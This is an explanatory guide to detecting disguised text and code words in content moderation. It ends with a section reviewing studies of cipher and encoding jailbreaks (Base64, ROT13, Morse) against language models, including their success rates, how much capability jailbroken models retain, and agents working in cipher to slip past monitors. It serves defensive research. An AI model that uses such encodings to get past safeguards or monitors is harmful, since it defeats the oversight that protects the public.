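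Removing spaces can create a banned word from innocent ones. "Red umbrella" becomes "redumbrella", which contains "dumb". This is another case of the Scunthorpe problem, but here the filter itself creates the offending string. Removing spaces only between single letters prevents this false match, and checking the result for whole words prevents many others. The filter should also keep the original text so that a moderator reviewing an alarm can see what the person wrote.

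### Training on altered text

Rules are less useful when a disguise has many forms. Korean writing groups letters into square blocks, and a writer can change the sound or shape of a block in many ways. For example, people write "멍멍이" ("doggy") as "댕댕이" because the blocks "멍" and "댕" look alike. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, collected such changes from online platforms, including travel sites, and turned them into rules for altering text. They used the rules to make a training set of 5,505 pairs, each with a toxic sentence and a neutral version.

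One multilingual classifier trained on unaltered Korean sentences reached an F1 of 0.951 on similar sentences but only 0.537 on altered ones. Training it on the altered sentences instead raised its score to 0.896 on altered text and 0.963 on unaltered text. Two classifiers developed mainly for English also improved, though one reached only 0.717 on altered text.

The researchers disguised the neutral sentences in this training set as well as the toxic ones. If they had altered only the toxic ones, the classifier could have learned to treat any odd spelling as a sign of abuse. For the same reason, the training examples for a social media filter should include disguised posts by sex educators and people discussing their own lives, as well as disguised abuse.

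However, the same rules produced the altered sentences for both training and testing. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019) points out that training on altered text requires some knowledge of the disguises people will use, and that people can easily change them. Training on one altered word may also not help with another, because swapping two letters breaks different words into quite different pieces. Training on altered text may also make the classifier worse on ordinary text.

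A filter's owner can check whether training carries over to new disguises by copying the design of *ContiGuard* (2026). *ContiGuard* alters a standard English collection in nine ways, trains a detector on one kind of alteration and tests it on the others. This imitates what happens when users invent new disguises after a filter's launch.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-text detectors, produced a similar test as a by-product. The researchers wanted to know whether to normalise text during training, during use, or both. Their training data included many texts in both plain and altered versions. They set each detector to flag 1% of human texts, then measured how many machine texts, including altered ones, it found.

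| Training text | Text in use | Machine texts found |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised | Not normalised | 79.5% |
| Not normalised | Not normalised | 93.8% |
| Normalised | Normalised | 94.5% |
| Not normalised | Normalised | 96.6% |

The detector performed best when the researchers trained it on the original text and normalised its input only in use. Normalising the training data turned many altered texts into exact copies of the plain ones, and the researchers' procedure discarded duplicates. In a sample of 1,892 texts from the collection that contained the altered versions, only 1,223 were still distinct after normalisation. The detector therefore lost its training examples of homoglyphs and invisible characters.

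Without training on homoglyphs or invisible characters, and without normalisation in use, the classifier found only 11.1% of machine texts with homoglyphs and 1.1% of those with invisible characters, even though it had trained on other alterations, such as misspellings. Adding the two alterations to its training raised the figures to 85.8% and 73.8%. Normalising text in use as well raised both to 97.0%, the same as for unaltered text. These changes made almost no difference on the other ten categories in the test.

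The results in the last three rows of the table are too close to rank with confidence, because three training runs of a single configuration differed by up to 10.7 points. The poor result in the first row is more reliable, since failures on two particular disguises explain it. A classifier trained only on cleaned text depends heavily on the cleaning. If a new homoglyph is missing from the table used for cleaning, the classifier receives text unlike anything it was trained on.

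Training on more altered text does not always improve a detector. Mady and colleagues also trained one on about six times as much text from the collection that includes altered versions. It detected 0.55 points more of the machine-written texts in that collection's own test, but 3.42 points fewer of those from another source. A site owner should therefore test a trained classifier on the site's ordinary posts as well as on disguised ones.

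### Reading characters or bytes

A character-level model avoids broken tokens by processing each character separately. A byte-level model instead processes the bytes that store each character, one for an English letter and two for a Cyrillic letter.

The byte-level model that Jigsaw built for Perspective still groups bytes together, but it learns how to do so. As Lees and colleagues describe it, the model considers blocks of one, two, three and four neighbouring bytes at each position in the text. It gives each block a weight and then combines them:

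X̂ᵢ = P₁,ᵢX₁,ᵢ + P₂,ᵢX₂,ᵢ + P₃,ᵢX₃,ᵢ + P₄,ᵢX₄,ᵢ.

Here X₁,ᵢ to X₄,ᵢ are lists of numbers that represent the four blocks at position i, and the weights P₁,ᵢ to P₄,ᵢ add up to 1. The model learns in training how to set the weights. An extra letter disturbs only the blocks near it, so the model can still use the others. For example, "idiiot" still contains "idi" and "iot", which also appear in "idiot".

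Lees and colleagues tested their byte-level model on English comments in which they had replaced letters at random with symbols, such as "4", "@" or "/\" for "a". They had not trained the model on such text. As they replaced more of the letters, up to half, all the models became less accurate, but the byte-level model remained more accurate than two token-based models and the older version of Perspective. This is the clearest evidence here that a classifier can get better at handling alterations it was not trained on, although the improvement came from the model's design and not from training on altered examples.

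They then trained the byte-level model and one of the token-based models on comments with 30% of the letters altered. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 50% is no better than guessing. The byte-level model reached 86.0%, which fully restored its performance. The token-based model reached 84.5%, still 2.1 points below its result on unaltered comments. Training on altered text accounted for much of the improvement in both models, and reading bytes gave a small further advantage.

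A byte-level model has to learn from examples that two letters look alike, because their bytes can be different. The Latin "a" is stored as 97 and the Cyrillic "а" as 208 followed by 176. Replacing homoglyphs first is therefore still worthwhile. A byte-level model also processes more units than one that reads whole words. Jigsaw reduced the extra computation by merging neighbouring positions, and in a load test the smaller version of its model handled 1,000 requests a second with a typical delay of 45 milliseconds.

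### Deciding which repair to use

| Disguise | First repair to try | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters, stylised letters | Rewriting | There is usually only one correct answer |
| Homoglyphs | Rewriting, in words that mix alphabets | A short table covers the common ones |
| Digits and symbols | Rewriting with a dictionary, then training | Many strings have several readings |
| Spaces added or removed | Rewriting with a dictionary, then training | Joining words can create false matches |
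| Missing or swapped letters, spelling by sound | Training | There are too many spellings for a table |

An owner who has only a keyword filter has to rely on rewriting, because there is no model to train. Rewriting is also quicker to update, since a moderator can add a new symbol to a table in minutes, whereas training requires labelled examples and another round of testing.

A large language model can restore the plain wording or judge the disguised text directly. In the Korean study, GPT-4.1 restored neutral sentences better than the smaller language models did, but some small classifiers trained on altered text matched or beat it at detecting toxicity. Newer language models are likely to do better, but a small classifier may still be cheaper for a site that checks millions of messages.

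False alarms can outweigh the gain from any repair if few people use disguises. Suppose a site receives 100,000 posts a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and 50 of those are disguised. Suppose also that rewriting altered spellings helps the filter catch 40 more harmful posts but makes it wrongly flag another 1% of the 99,000 harmless ones, which adds 990 false alarms a day.

The owner can reduce this problem by applying the steps separately. Removing invisible characters rarely changes the meaning of a text, so the filter can do it for every post and act on the result. Changing digits back to letters and joining separated letters are more likely to change the meaning. If a post looks harmful only after those steps, the filter can send it to a moderator instead of blocking it.

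## Keeping up with euphemisms and code words

An ordinary word used as code, such as "pot" for marijuana, is spelled normally, so correcting the spelling can't reveal its meaning. Replacing every "pot" with "marijuana" would also change "a pot of soup".

A code word's ordinary meaning is often far more common than its coded one. "Fenty", for example, is slang for the opioid fentanyl and also the name of a make-up brand. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) found 492 tweets containing the word in a 1% sample of Twitter from September 2022. Only 6.7%, about 33, concerned opioids. A keyword filter that flagged every "fenty" would have wrongly flagged the other 459.

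The owner of a filter can handle such words in a repeating cycle:

1. Find words that may have acquired a coded meaning.
2. Work out what each one stands for.
3. Have people confirm it.
4. Apply the coded meaning only where the context supports it.
5. Retire the entry when usage changes.

### Finding candidates

Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, built a program for the first two steps. It needs a large collection of posts and a list of plain words for a forbidden topic, such as drug names. It works because a code word for heroin tends to appear in the same sort of sentence as "heroin".

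The program collects sentences that contain a listed word, hides the word, and uses the language model BERT to predict it. The researchers had first trained BERT further on the same posts to adapt it to how the members write. Many sentences are not useful because too many different words could fill the gap. For example, "Why is it so hard to find ___?" could end in "heroin", "jobs" or "him". The program therefore keeps a sentence only if a listed word is among BERT's five most likely predictions.

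It then gives every word c in BERT's vocabulary a score,

w(c) = Σ h(c, m),

where h(c, m) is the probability that c fills the gap in sentence m, and the sum covers all the sentences it kept. If "pot" has a probability of 8% in one sentence, 5% in a second and 12% in a third, its score is 0.25. The highest-scoring words are the candidates.

Zhu and colleagues tested the program on Reddit posts about drugs, a mixed collection of text about weapons, and posts about sex from the social network Gab. They checked the candidate drug terms against a list of slang from the US Drug Enforcement Administration and the others against slang dictionaries.

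| Topic | Posts | Correct among top 10 | Correct among top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 1,271,907 | 50% | 36% |
| Weapons | 310,898 | 40% | 20% |
| Sexuality | 2,894,869 | 70% | 19% |

Discarding the uninformative sentences helped, since only 30% of the top ten drug candidates were correct without that step. The real figures may be somewhat higher than those in the table, because the reference lists were incomplete. When the researchers examined ten drug candidates that had counted as wrong, they judged only five to be real errors. They did not measure recall, so nobody knows how many code words the program missed. This could be a serious gap, because the 2025 study *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* found that many methods using context had low recall, even though they generally detected drug slang better than methods using the word alone.

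The program did much worse in a preliminary test on hate speech. People in the test data used racial slurs interchangeably with general swearwords, so the surrounding sentences gave fewer clues than they do for a word like "pot", which always refers to the same drug. The program also cannot propose a newly invented word, because it chooses only from BERT's existing vocabulary.

Invented words are easier to notice because dictionaries don't contain them, but dictionaries don't contain most typing errors either. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of Korean newspapers that produced 1,627,371 unknown strings over five years. Automatic filtering and expert review left 1,269, fewer than one in a thousand. Experts found another 516 by looking for phrases such as "a neologism called X", which writers use to introduce a word they expect readers not to know.

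Language models can take over much of the sorting. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) also collected new Korean words, using a program that ranked 3.9 million candidates by resemblance to known ones and kept the top 2,000. Only 19% of these were really new words. A language model then checked dated examples of each candidate, and a human annotator who reviewed 200 of the words it accepted agreed on 95.5% of them. Most new words are harmless, so a filter's owner would still have to pick out the few that matter.

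### Working out the meaning

For the second step, Zhu and colleagues' program collects sentences containing a candidate such as "weed" and hides the word. One classifier discards sentences that don't seem to be about drugs. Another guesses which drug name fits the gap in each remaining sentence, and the program proposes the most common guess as the candidate's meaning. In their example, the classifier guesses marijuana for "weed" 36,100 times and ecstasy 4,200 times.

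The top guess was right for 20% of the drug terms, 33% of the weapon terms and 32% of the sexual ones. Random guessing among the 33 drug names would have been right 3% of the time, so the method did better than chance, but a moderator who accepted its first answer would usually be wrong about drugs. The correct drug was among the top three guesses 38% of the time.

Large language models can propose a meaning in words instead of choosing from a list. In *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*, Fillies and Paschke (2024) tested GPT-4 on 69 of the 70 algospeak terms that Steen and colleagues had collected for their 2023 study of TikTok creators. GPT-4 decoded all 17 unfamiliar respellings, such as "@b0rt!0n", but only 13 of 21 emoji and 5 of 7 ordinary words with a coded meaning. It interpreted "le dollar bean" as the Lebanese pound. When the researchers gave it an example sentence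 for each of the 14 terms it had got wrong, it corrected 13.

The test conditions were easy because the prompts told GPT-4 what kind of disguise to expect, and the researchers had refined those prompts using the same terms they tested. Newspapers had also written about many of the terms by 2022, so GPT-4 may have learned the answers in training. Fillies and Paschke warn that it could do worse on newer language.

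Two later tests used harder vocabulary. In *IYKYK*, De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.3 to define words from Incels, a misogynist forum whose members constantly invent terms, and had experts grade the definitions. Kim and colleagues tested 21 models on Korean words that first appeared after each model's training data ended, and counted only fully correct definitions.

| Test | Model | Correct from the word alone | Correct with examples of use |
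|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok algospeak (Fillies and Paschke) | GPT-4 | 79.4% | 98.5% (one sentence, where needed) |
| Incel terms (de Kock and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 | 44.7% | 90.3% (ten posts) |
| New Korean words (Kim and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Flash | 25.8% | 51.8% (one sentence) |
| New Korean words (Kim and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.5% | 41.5% (one sentence) |

The two Korean rows can't be used to rank the models, because the models were tested on different words. GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended 13 months later than the other model's, so its test used newer words. It defined 57.5% of the older words unaided. Examples helped a great deal in every row, and they are easy to supply, because a site that has noticed a suspicious word already has posts containing it. The results for incel terms suggest using ten posts instead of one, although those terms may not have been new to the model.

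A model may also recognise a new use of a word without being able to define it. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Chinese words that had acquired a second meaning, such as "fish farming" for keeping several romantic prospects at once. GPT-5.1 and the leading Chinese models defined 55% to 67% of them. Shown four sentences containing the same word, they picked the one with the new meaning 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A language model wrote many of the sentences, and real posts can be less clear. A filter could use this ability to collect posts in which a familiar word looks out of place, and leave the definition to a person.

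### Having people confirm it

A wrong entry in a list of code words does more damage than a single wrong decision, because the filter applies it to every later post. De Kock and colleagues had specialists check their lists before using them. A program picked 3,050 words each from Incels and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, based on how members used them. Sociologists who study these groups saw each word with ten posts and judged whether seeing it in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think the writer belonged to the group. They accepted 1,401 words from Incels but only 399 from Stormfront.

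That question can help identify members of a group, but not harmful posts, because extremists also use their slang to discuss dinner and exercise. A moderator who confirms an entry therefore has to record what the word means and, separately, which uses of it break the site's rules. The moderator should also look at posts from outside the group, because a word may look sinister in ten posts from Incels when everyone else on the site uses it innocently.

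A single post is weak evidence of a code. In *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online*, a 2025 article for the research network VOX-Pol, Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe describe a TikTok comment that put the number 23 beside a DNA emoji. They suggest it might refer to the "white race", since W is the 23rd letter of the alphabet. They may be right, but human cells also have 23 pairs of chromosomes. A moderator would need more examples, preferably from people whose other comments make the meaning clear. The article also reports 88 as code for "Heil Hitler", since H is the eighth letter. That code is much better established, but many people write 88 because they were born in 1988.

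### Applying a code word only in context

In 2016, racist users on Twitter began calling Black people "googles", Jews "skypes" and Chinese people "bings", partly to get past automatic moderation. Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, labelled 1,999 tweets containing these and similar words, 1,048 as hateful and 951 as harmless. The harmless tweets included some about video calls and one in which a user told a racist that everyone now knew what the words meant. That user wrote several of the words in their coded sense, so a filter that only decoded them would have flagged someone objecting to the abuse.

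Magu and colleagues trained a classifier on the words in each tweet, ignoring their order. It caught 873 of the hateful tweets (83.3%) but also flagged 236 of the harmless ones (24.8%). These false positives would matter much more on a live site, where hateful uses of "skype" were a small minority. If 10,000 tweets contained the word and 100 were hateful, a classifier with these rates would catch 83 of the hateful tweets and wrongly flag 2,455 others, so about 3% of the tweets it flagged would be hateful.

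Language models judge context better than word lists do. Carpenter and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the "fenty" tweets. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.824 to 0.972, while the best word list scored 0.126. On "smack", which can mean heroin but usually means a blow, the models scored between 0.540 and 0.862, and the best list scored 0.009.

To test the models on unfamiliar slang, the researchers took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 that used the same slang words innocently, then replaced the slang in both sets with Pokémon names. On average, the models found 58.7% of the opioid tweets (about 47 of 80), and 98.1% of the tweets they flagged were about opioids (about one false alarm). The models had already learned the words as Pokémon names, which may have caused them to miss some tweets, so completely new slang might be easier to detect.

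One false alarm in 80 is a low rate, but 80 harmless tweets are too few to predict the rate on a live site. If that rate held for the 10,000 tweets in the example above, the models would find 59 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 124 others. A moderator could reasonably review those 183 tweets, but deleting them automatically would remove about twice as many harmless tweets as harmful ones.

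The choice of model also affects the balance between misses and false alarms. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models on coded restaurant and product reviews in Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest recall, the small model Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1 score.

A language model may also decline to answer. GPT-4's content restrictions stopped it from processing 987 of the tweets containing "lean", which can refer to a drink made with codeine. Carpenter and colleagues counted refusals as "not opioid-related" because most of the tweets that caused errors were about something else. In content moderation, that choice would let the most explicit posts through. The filter should record a refusal as "undecided" and send the post to a human reviewer.

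Some words stay ambiguous even after a moderator has confirmed that they are used as code. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) lists "Abdul", a common given name that extremists use as a slur for Muslims, and shows it in both coded and innocent use. Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe found commenters using a watermelon emoji to demean Black people, while other users, as described earlier, use the watermelon as a symbol for Palestinians. A list can record both meanings, but a moderator needs the rest of the conversation to determine which one applies.

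### What blocking "mascara" would do

On TikTok, "mascara" can refer to sexual assault. According to Cliffipedia, a copy of Wikipedia's article on algospeak, the actress Julia Fox left an unsympathetic comment on a post that used the word this way. She did not know this meaning and later apologised.

Suppose 10,000 posts a day contain "mascara", of which 9,600 are about make-up, 380 come from people discussing an assault or supporting someone who went through one, and 20 mock or threaten victims.

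| What the filter does | Abusive posts stopped | Make-up posts blocked | Survivors' posts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the word | 20 | 9,600 | 380 |
| Decodes it in context, then blocks the subject | 20 | 0 | 380 |
| Decodes it in context, then judges what the post does | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The table assumes a filter that never makes a mistake, so real results would be worse in every row. In the middle row, the filter decodes the disguise perfectly but blocks people who used it to discuss the subject harmlessly, the same mistake described earlier with sex educators' respellings.

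For the last row, the site has to decide whether "mascara" means assault in this post, and separately whether the writer is describing an experience, offering help or attacking somebody. The second question would arise even if the writer had used the plain word. If the site can't yet answer that question reliably, it can leave the decoded post up and send it to a moderator or show the writer a link to a support service. It could also add a short label explaining the word to readers who don't know its coded meaning, as Fox didn't. But a survivor may have chosen the word to avoid strangers' attention, so the writer should be able to refuse the label.

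### How extremist code words spread

A code word can reach people who don't know where it came from. Benzoni (2026), in *Lexical laundering*, traced this for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism. Benzoni searched for about 1,000 keywords in data from more than 15 platforms between September 2025 and March 2026. Only 30% to 50% of the matches were relevant, so Benzoni used a language model to sort them, which left about 305,000 antisemitic posts.

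Benzoni describes how terms spread from 4chan, an anonymous message board, to mainstream social media. Words that outsiders can take for harmless slang spread further than openly abusive terms, which rarely get far. For example, nearly three-quarters of the uses of one group of antisemitic slurs, formed with a homophobic suffix, were on 4chan.

"Goyslop" is the clearest example. "Goy" is the Hebrew and Yiddish word for a non-Jew, and "slop" is bad food. The term began on 4chan in a conspiracy theory that Jewish elites use processed food to weaken everyone else. Until 2023 it appeared almost entirely on forums. In late 2025 its use rose sharply on X, with smaller increases on other platforms. Health and wellness creators helped spread it, and one used it in 37 videos in six months. Some people still use the word to refer to the conspiracy theory, while others just mean junk food.

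The original meaning survives partly because users teach it to each other. Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe read comments under one TikTok video, a Daily Mail clip of Elon Musk's gesture at an event for Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and found some commenters explaining to others how to use the coded terms correctly. The video had 131,000 comments, and the researchers do not say how common these explanations were.

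People can use a code without knowing what it means. GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology, describes a TikTok trend called "gnome hunting" that carried an antisemitic message. Some creators took their videos down and apologised when they found out. Banning everyone who used the code would have punished these creators along with the people who started the trend.

Benzoni argues that newer moderation systems, which compare the meanings of texts instead of matching words, will also miss a term like "goyslop" because it appears in ordinary talk about food. Benzoni reports no test of such a system, and the study's own language model sorted posts by context well, with an F1 of 0.87 on hand-labelled samples. But Zhu and colleagues' method does have a weak point here. They expected it to be hard to evade because a writer would have to change the whole sentence and might confuse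 readers, but a wellness post about "goyslop" needs no such change.

If a post doesn't make the writer's meaning clear, the account's other posts may help. Magu and colleagues counted the tweets their classifier flagged for each user and found that, in their sample, a threshold of four worked best for finding habitual abusers with few mistakes. Someone who repeats a word from a diet video once would stay below that threshold. Users who write about the same subject every day could still reach it through false alarms, so a moderator would have to read the posts before acting.

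### Retiring an entry

An entry goes out of date when the coded use dies out or the ordinary use becomes far more common. The suffix "-maxxing", as in "looksmaxxing", came from incel forums and now appears in ordinary talk about self-improvement. A filter that still treated it as a sign of extremism would flag people discussing their sleep or skin. Extremists have meanwhile attached the suffix to new words, so the owner should replace the entry for "-maxxing" with entries for the specific abusive compounds.

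To decide when to retire an entry, a moderator can regularly check a random sample of recent posts containing the word. A sample of 100 posts can miss a coded use that is still current. If 3% of posts containing the word used it as code, the sample would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). On a site with 10,000 such posts a day, 3% would be 300 coded posts a day. The moderator needs a larger sample for common words, or one that also includes posts from accounts known to have used the code.

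When a site retires an entry, the filter should stop acting on the word, but the site should keep counting how often people use it. "Gorillion", an invented number that Holocaust deniers use to mock the count of Jewish victims, was used at a steady, low rate on forums for years. Its use on X rose sharply in October 2023, as the war in Gaza began. Benzoni recommends treating a sudden increase in an old forum word as an early warning. A moderator who saw the increase in the counts would know to review the word again, and the old entry would already contain its meaning and examples.

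## Guarding a language model against ciphers and encodings

Language models can read some encodings that few people would bother to decode. In 2023, some leading models answered encoded versions of harmful requests that they refused in plain English.

### Why encoded requests worked

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection that includes computer code and technical documents, so it picks up common encodings without being deliberately taught them. In later safety training, developers teach it to refuse harmful requests, probably using examples in ordinary language. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argue in *Jailbroken* that the model can therefore understand harmful requests in encodings where it is less likely to refuse them. They call this mismatched generalisation.

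They could test the idea only by examining the models' replies, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep the training data for GPT-4 and Claude private. They sent 32 harmful requests, based on the two companies' own safety tests, to GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 in plain and encoded form, and read every reply. In the table, "answered" means that the model gave an answer on the harmful subject, and "unclear" mostly means that it did not understand the request. The remaining replies were refusals.

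| Encoding | "you idiot" | GPT-4 answered | GPT-4 unclear | Claude answered | Claude unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | you idiot | 3% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Leetspeak | y0u 1d10t | 9% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Vowels removed | y dt | 16% | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| ROT13 (each letter moves 13 places) | lbh vqvbg | 16% | 62% | 3% | 91% |
| Base64 | eW91IGlkaW90 | 34% | 0% | 38% | 6% |

Each request accounts for about three percentage points. GPT-4 answered three requests written in leetspeak and one in plain English, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of Base64 was much clearer, as GPT-4 answered 11 requests and Claude answered 12. Base64 is a standard way of storing files as text, which turns every three bytes into four characters. Both the requests and the answers were in Base64 in this test. When only the request or only the answer was in Base64, GPT-4 answered at most 9%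 of the requests.

An encoded request succeeds only if the model understands it and then fails to refuse. If R is the share of requests the model understands, and F is the share of those it refuses, the success rate is

R × (1 − F).

GPT-4 understood every Base64 request and refused 66% of them, so it answered 34%. It understood only 12 of the 32 ROT13 requests and answered 5, or 16% of the total. The ROT13 rate was lower because GPT-4 often couldn't read the requests. Its refusals were no more reliable than with Base64, since it answered 42% of the ROT13 requests it understood. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the Base64 requests because it could not understand 91% of them.

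The formula resembles the earlier one for a writer trying to reach human readers past a filter. A more capable model has a higher R, so encoded requests will succeed more often unless its refusals also improve. Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they call safety-capability parity. For example, a safeguard classifier that cannot read Base64 cannot recognize a harmful request written in it.

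They also doubt that developers can fix the problem one attack at a time. Claude v1.3 refused every request that used role play, a well-known trick that Anthropic had apparently trained it to resist, but it still answered 38% of the requests encoded in Base64.

### Ciphers with examples

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, gave the models more help by explaining the cipher before each request and including three encoded examples of harmful answers. The table shows their results for English requests about crime. Human annotators checked whether 50 replies for each cipher made sense, and GPT-4 judged whether each of the full set of replies was harmful.

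| Encoding | GPT-3.5 Turbo: made sense | Harmful | GPT-4: made sense | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with the same harmful examples | 100% | 3.5% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Letters as code numbers (ASCII) | 48% | 37.2% | 100% | 68.3% |
| Morse code | 0% | not measured | 86% | 55.3% |
| Each letter moves 3 places | 0% | not measured | 94% | 73.4% |
| Alphabet reversed | 0% | not measured | 24% | not measured |

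GPT-4 was more capable than the other model but less safe when messages were encoded, as mismatched generalisation predicts. The encoding was only part of the cause, because GPT-4's rate of unsafe replies fell when the researchers replaced the harmful examples with harmless ones. It dropped from 73.4% to 25.6% for the three-place shift and from 68.3% to 2.0% for code numbers.

In another test, they told GPT-4 that the conversation was in cipher but left all the text in ordinary English. It gave harmful replies 70.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% when they called the language "English". The pretence and the harmful examples together were enough to change the model's behaviour, even though no words were hidden.

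GPT-4's failures do not extend to every cipher or every model. Ciphers the researchers made by shuffling the alphabet did not work, even with more than ten examples, which suggests that the models could read only character ciphers that appeared in their pretraining data. Claude 2, a model from the same year, gave sensible replies to 96% of requests in code numbers, and none of the replies was harmful, so a model can understand an encoding without complying with harmful requests written in it.

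### How much accuracy a cipher costs

Even a model that can read a cipher may reason less well while using it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks that split up the request and obscured the answer. If every jailbreak reduced accuracy this much, attackers who got past the safeguards would receive unreliable help.

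Anthropic tested that hope in May 2026, in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues). The researchers collected 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked real safeguards, either as specialist testers or through Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. The researchers applied them to harmless multiple-choice questions from five collections, mostly about biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of putting the question and kept the best score, as a persistent attacker would.

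They measured the relative loss of accuracy,

1 − (accuracy under the jailbreak ÷ accuracy in plain text).

Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in the study, scored 64.6% on GPQA Diamond in plain text and an average of 39.1% under the jailbreaks, a relative loss of about 39%. Its average loss across all five collections was 33.1%, compared with 7.7% for Opus 4.6, the strongest model, reasoning at maximum effort.

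| Question set | Haiku 4.5, plain | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, plain | Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP (biology) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

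Nearly two-thirds of Opus 4.6's remaining accuracy loss came from CloningScenarios. Its questions are long, and the median jailbreak added almost 16,000 tokens to them. Models generally lost more accuracy when a jailbreak added more tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.69 (1 would mean the two orders matched exactly). How unusual the encoded text looked made no clear difference.

These averages include nine jailbreaks that were not ciphers and that barely reduced the stronger models' performance, so the ciphers alone probably reduced performance more than the averages suggest. Leetspeak, Base64 and Morse code hardly affected the more capable models, but a handful of complex ciphers were difficult for all of them. In the replies that the researchers examined, successful decoding was associated with correct answers, and Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

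The researchers tested which jailbreaks would get past Anthropic's deployed safeguard classifier by applying each one to 25 harmful biology requests and sending them to three guarded models. Most ciphers rarely passed, including those that did not reduce the model's accuracy. Some complex ciphers passed 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The strongest attack in the study was an automated search that needed no cipher and barely reduced accuracy.

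With only 25 requests, the margin of error on a rate of 52% is about 20 points. The rates also count every exchange that the classifier did not block, even if the model refused the request or misread the cipher and wrote nonsense. The share of requests that produced harmful help could therefore be much lower than 92%.

Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to rely on lost accuracy as a protection. Their figures support this, since a loss of a third leaves most of the model's ability intact, and more capable models in the study generally lost less. The researchers tested only Claude models, though, and assumed that a jailbreak degrades answers about harmful subjects as much as answers about harmless ones.

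Longer tasks may be harder to carry out in cipher. The researchers also tried nine of the jailbreaks on a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, working as an agent that searched the web and instructed other agents. Its average relative loss was 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for ordinary questions. At first the agent decoded its instructions and then worked in plain text, which a monitor could read. Even after the researchers told it to stay in cipher and gave it examples, between a quarter and three-quarters of its steps were in plain text, depending on the cipher. These results are preliminary, and a more careful attacker might do better, but they suggest that checking an agent's intermediate steps can reveal the purpose of an encoded request.

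### Encodings and the newest judges

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) compared several kinds of safeguard classifier, including general language models asked to judge requests. These models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three versions of the Chinese model GLM. The paper also tested Jev, a commercial judge from TypeSafe AI that returns only probabilities for questions its customer has set.

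All six judges received the same 100 harmful requests. GPT-6 Astra and Jev each flagged 79 of the requests when they were in plain English. The researchers then disguised the requests and calculated the attack success rate.

- **Chinese translation:** All six judges had rates between 8% and 14%, too close together to rank.
- **Homoglyphs:** Jev let none through. It was the only judge with a rate of zero, so GPT-6 Astra missed at least one.
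- **Leetspeak and Base64:** These were Jev's weakest points among the encodings, at 9% and 10%. The study found no overall advantage for Jev or for the language models on this kind of disguise.

Rates this low are hard to interpret without knowing how often the judges change their decisions on identical requests, so Li and colleagues sent the unaltered requests again. Jev changed 1.0% of its decisions, GPT-6 Astra 7.5%, and the other four judges between 4.8% and 8.6%. Jev's misses on leetspeak and Base64 must therefore come mostly from the encoding. For GPT-6 Astra, inconsistency could account for much of the apparent effect of translating requests into Chinese.

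The two figures are only roughly comparable. The attack success rate counts harmful requests that went from flagged to passed, whereas the inconsistency figure counts changes of decision in either direction, on both harmful and harmless requests.

The translation test was also flawed at first because the language model that Li and colleagues used as a translator silently refused 43% of the harmful requests. In that run, Jev seemed far better than the language models, with a rate of 8% against 23% to 38%. The gap disappeared once the researchers had a translation of every request. Anyone who uses a language model to prepare test items should check that it prepared all of them.

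The study did not test whether the model behind a judge would refuse the requests that the judge let through. It measured false alarms only on plain requests, where Jev wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless ones and GPT-6 Astra 15%. These rates are high partly because the harmless requests came from a set designed to resemble harmful ones.

### Decoding before judging

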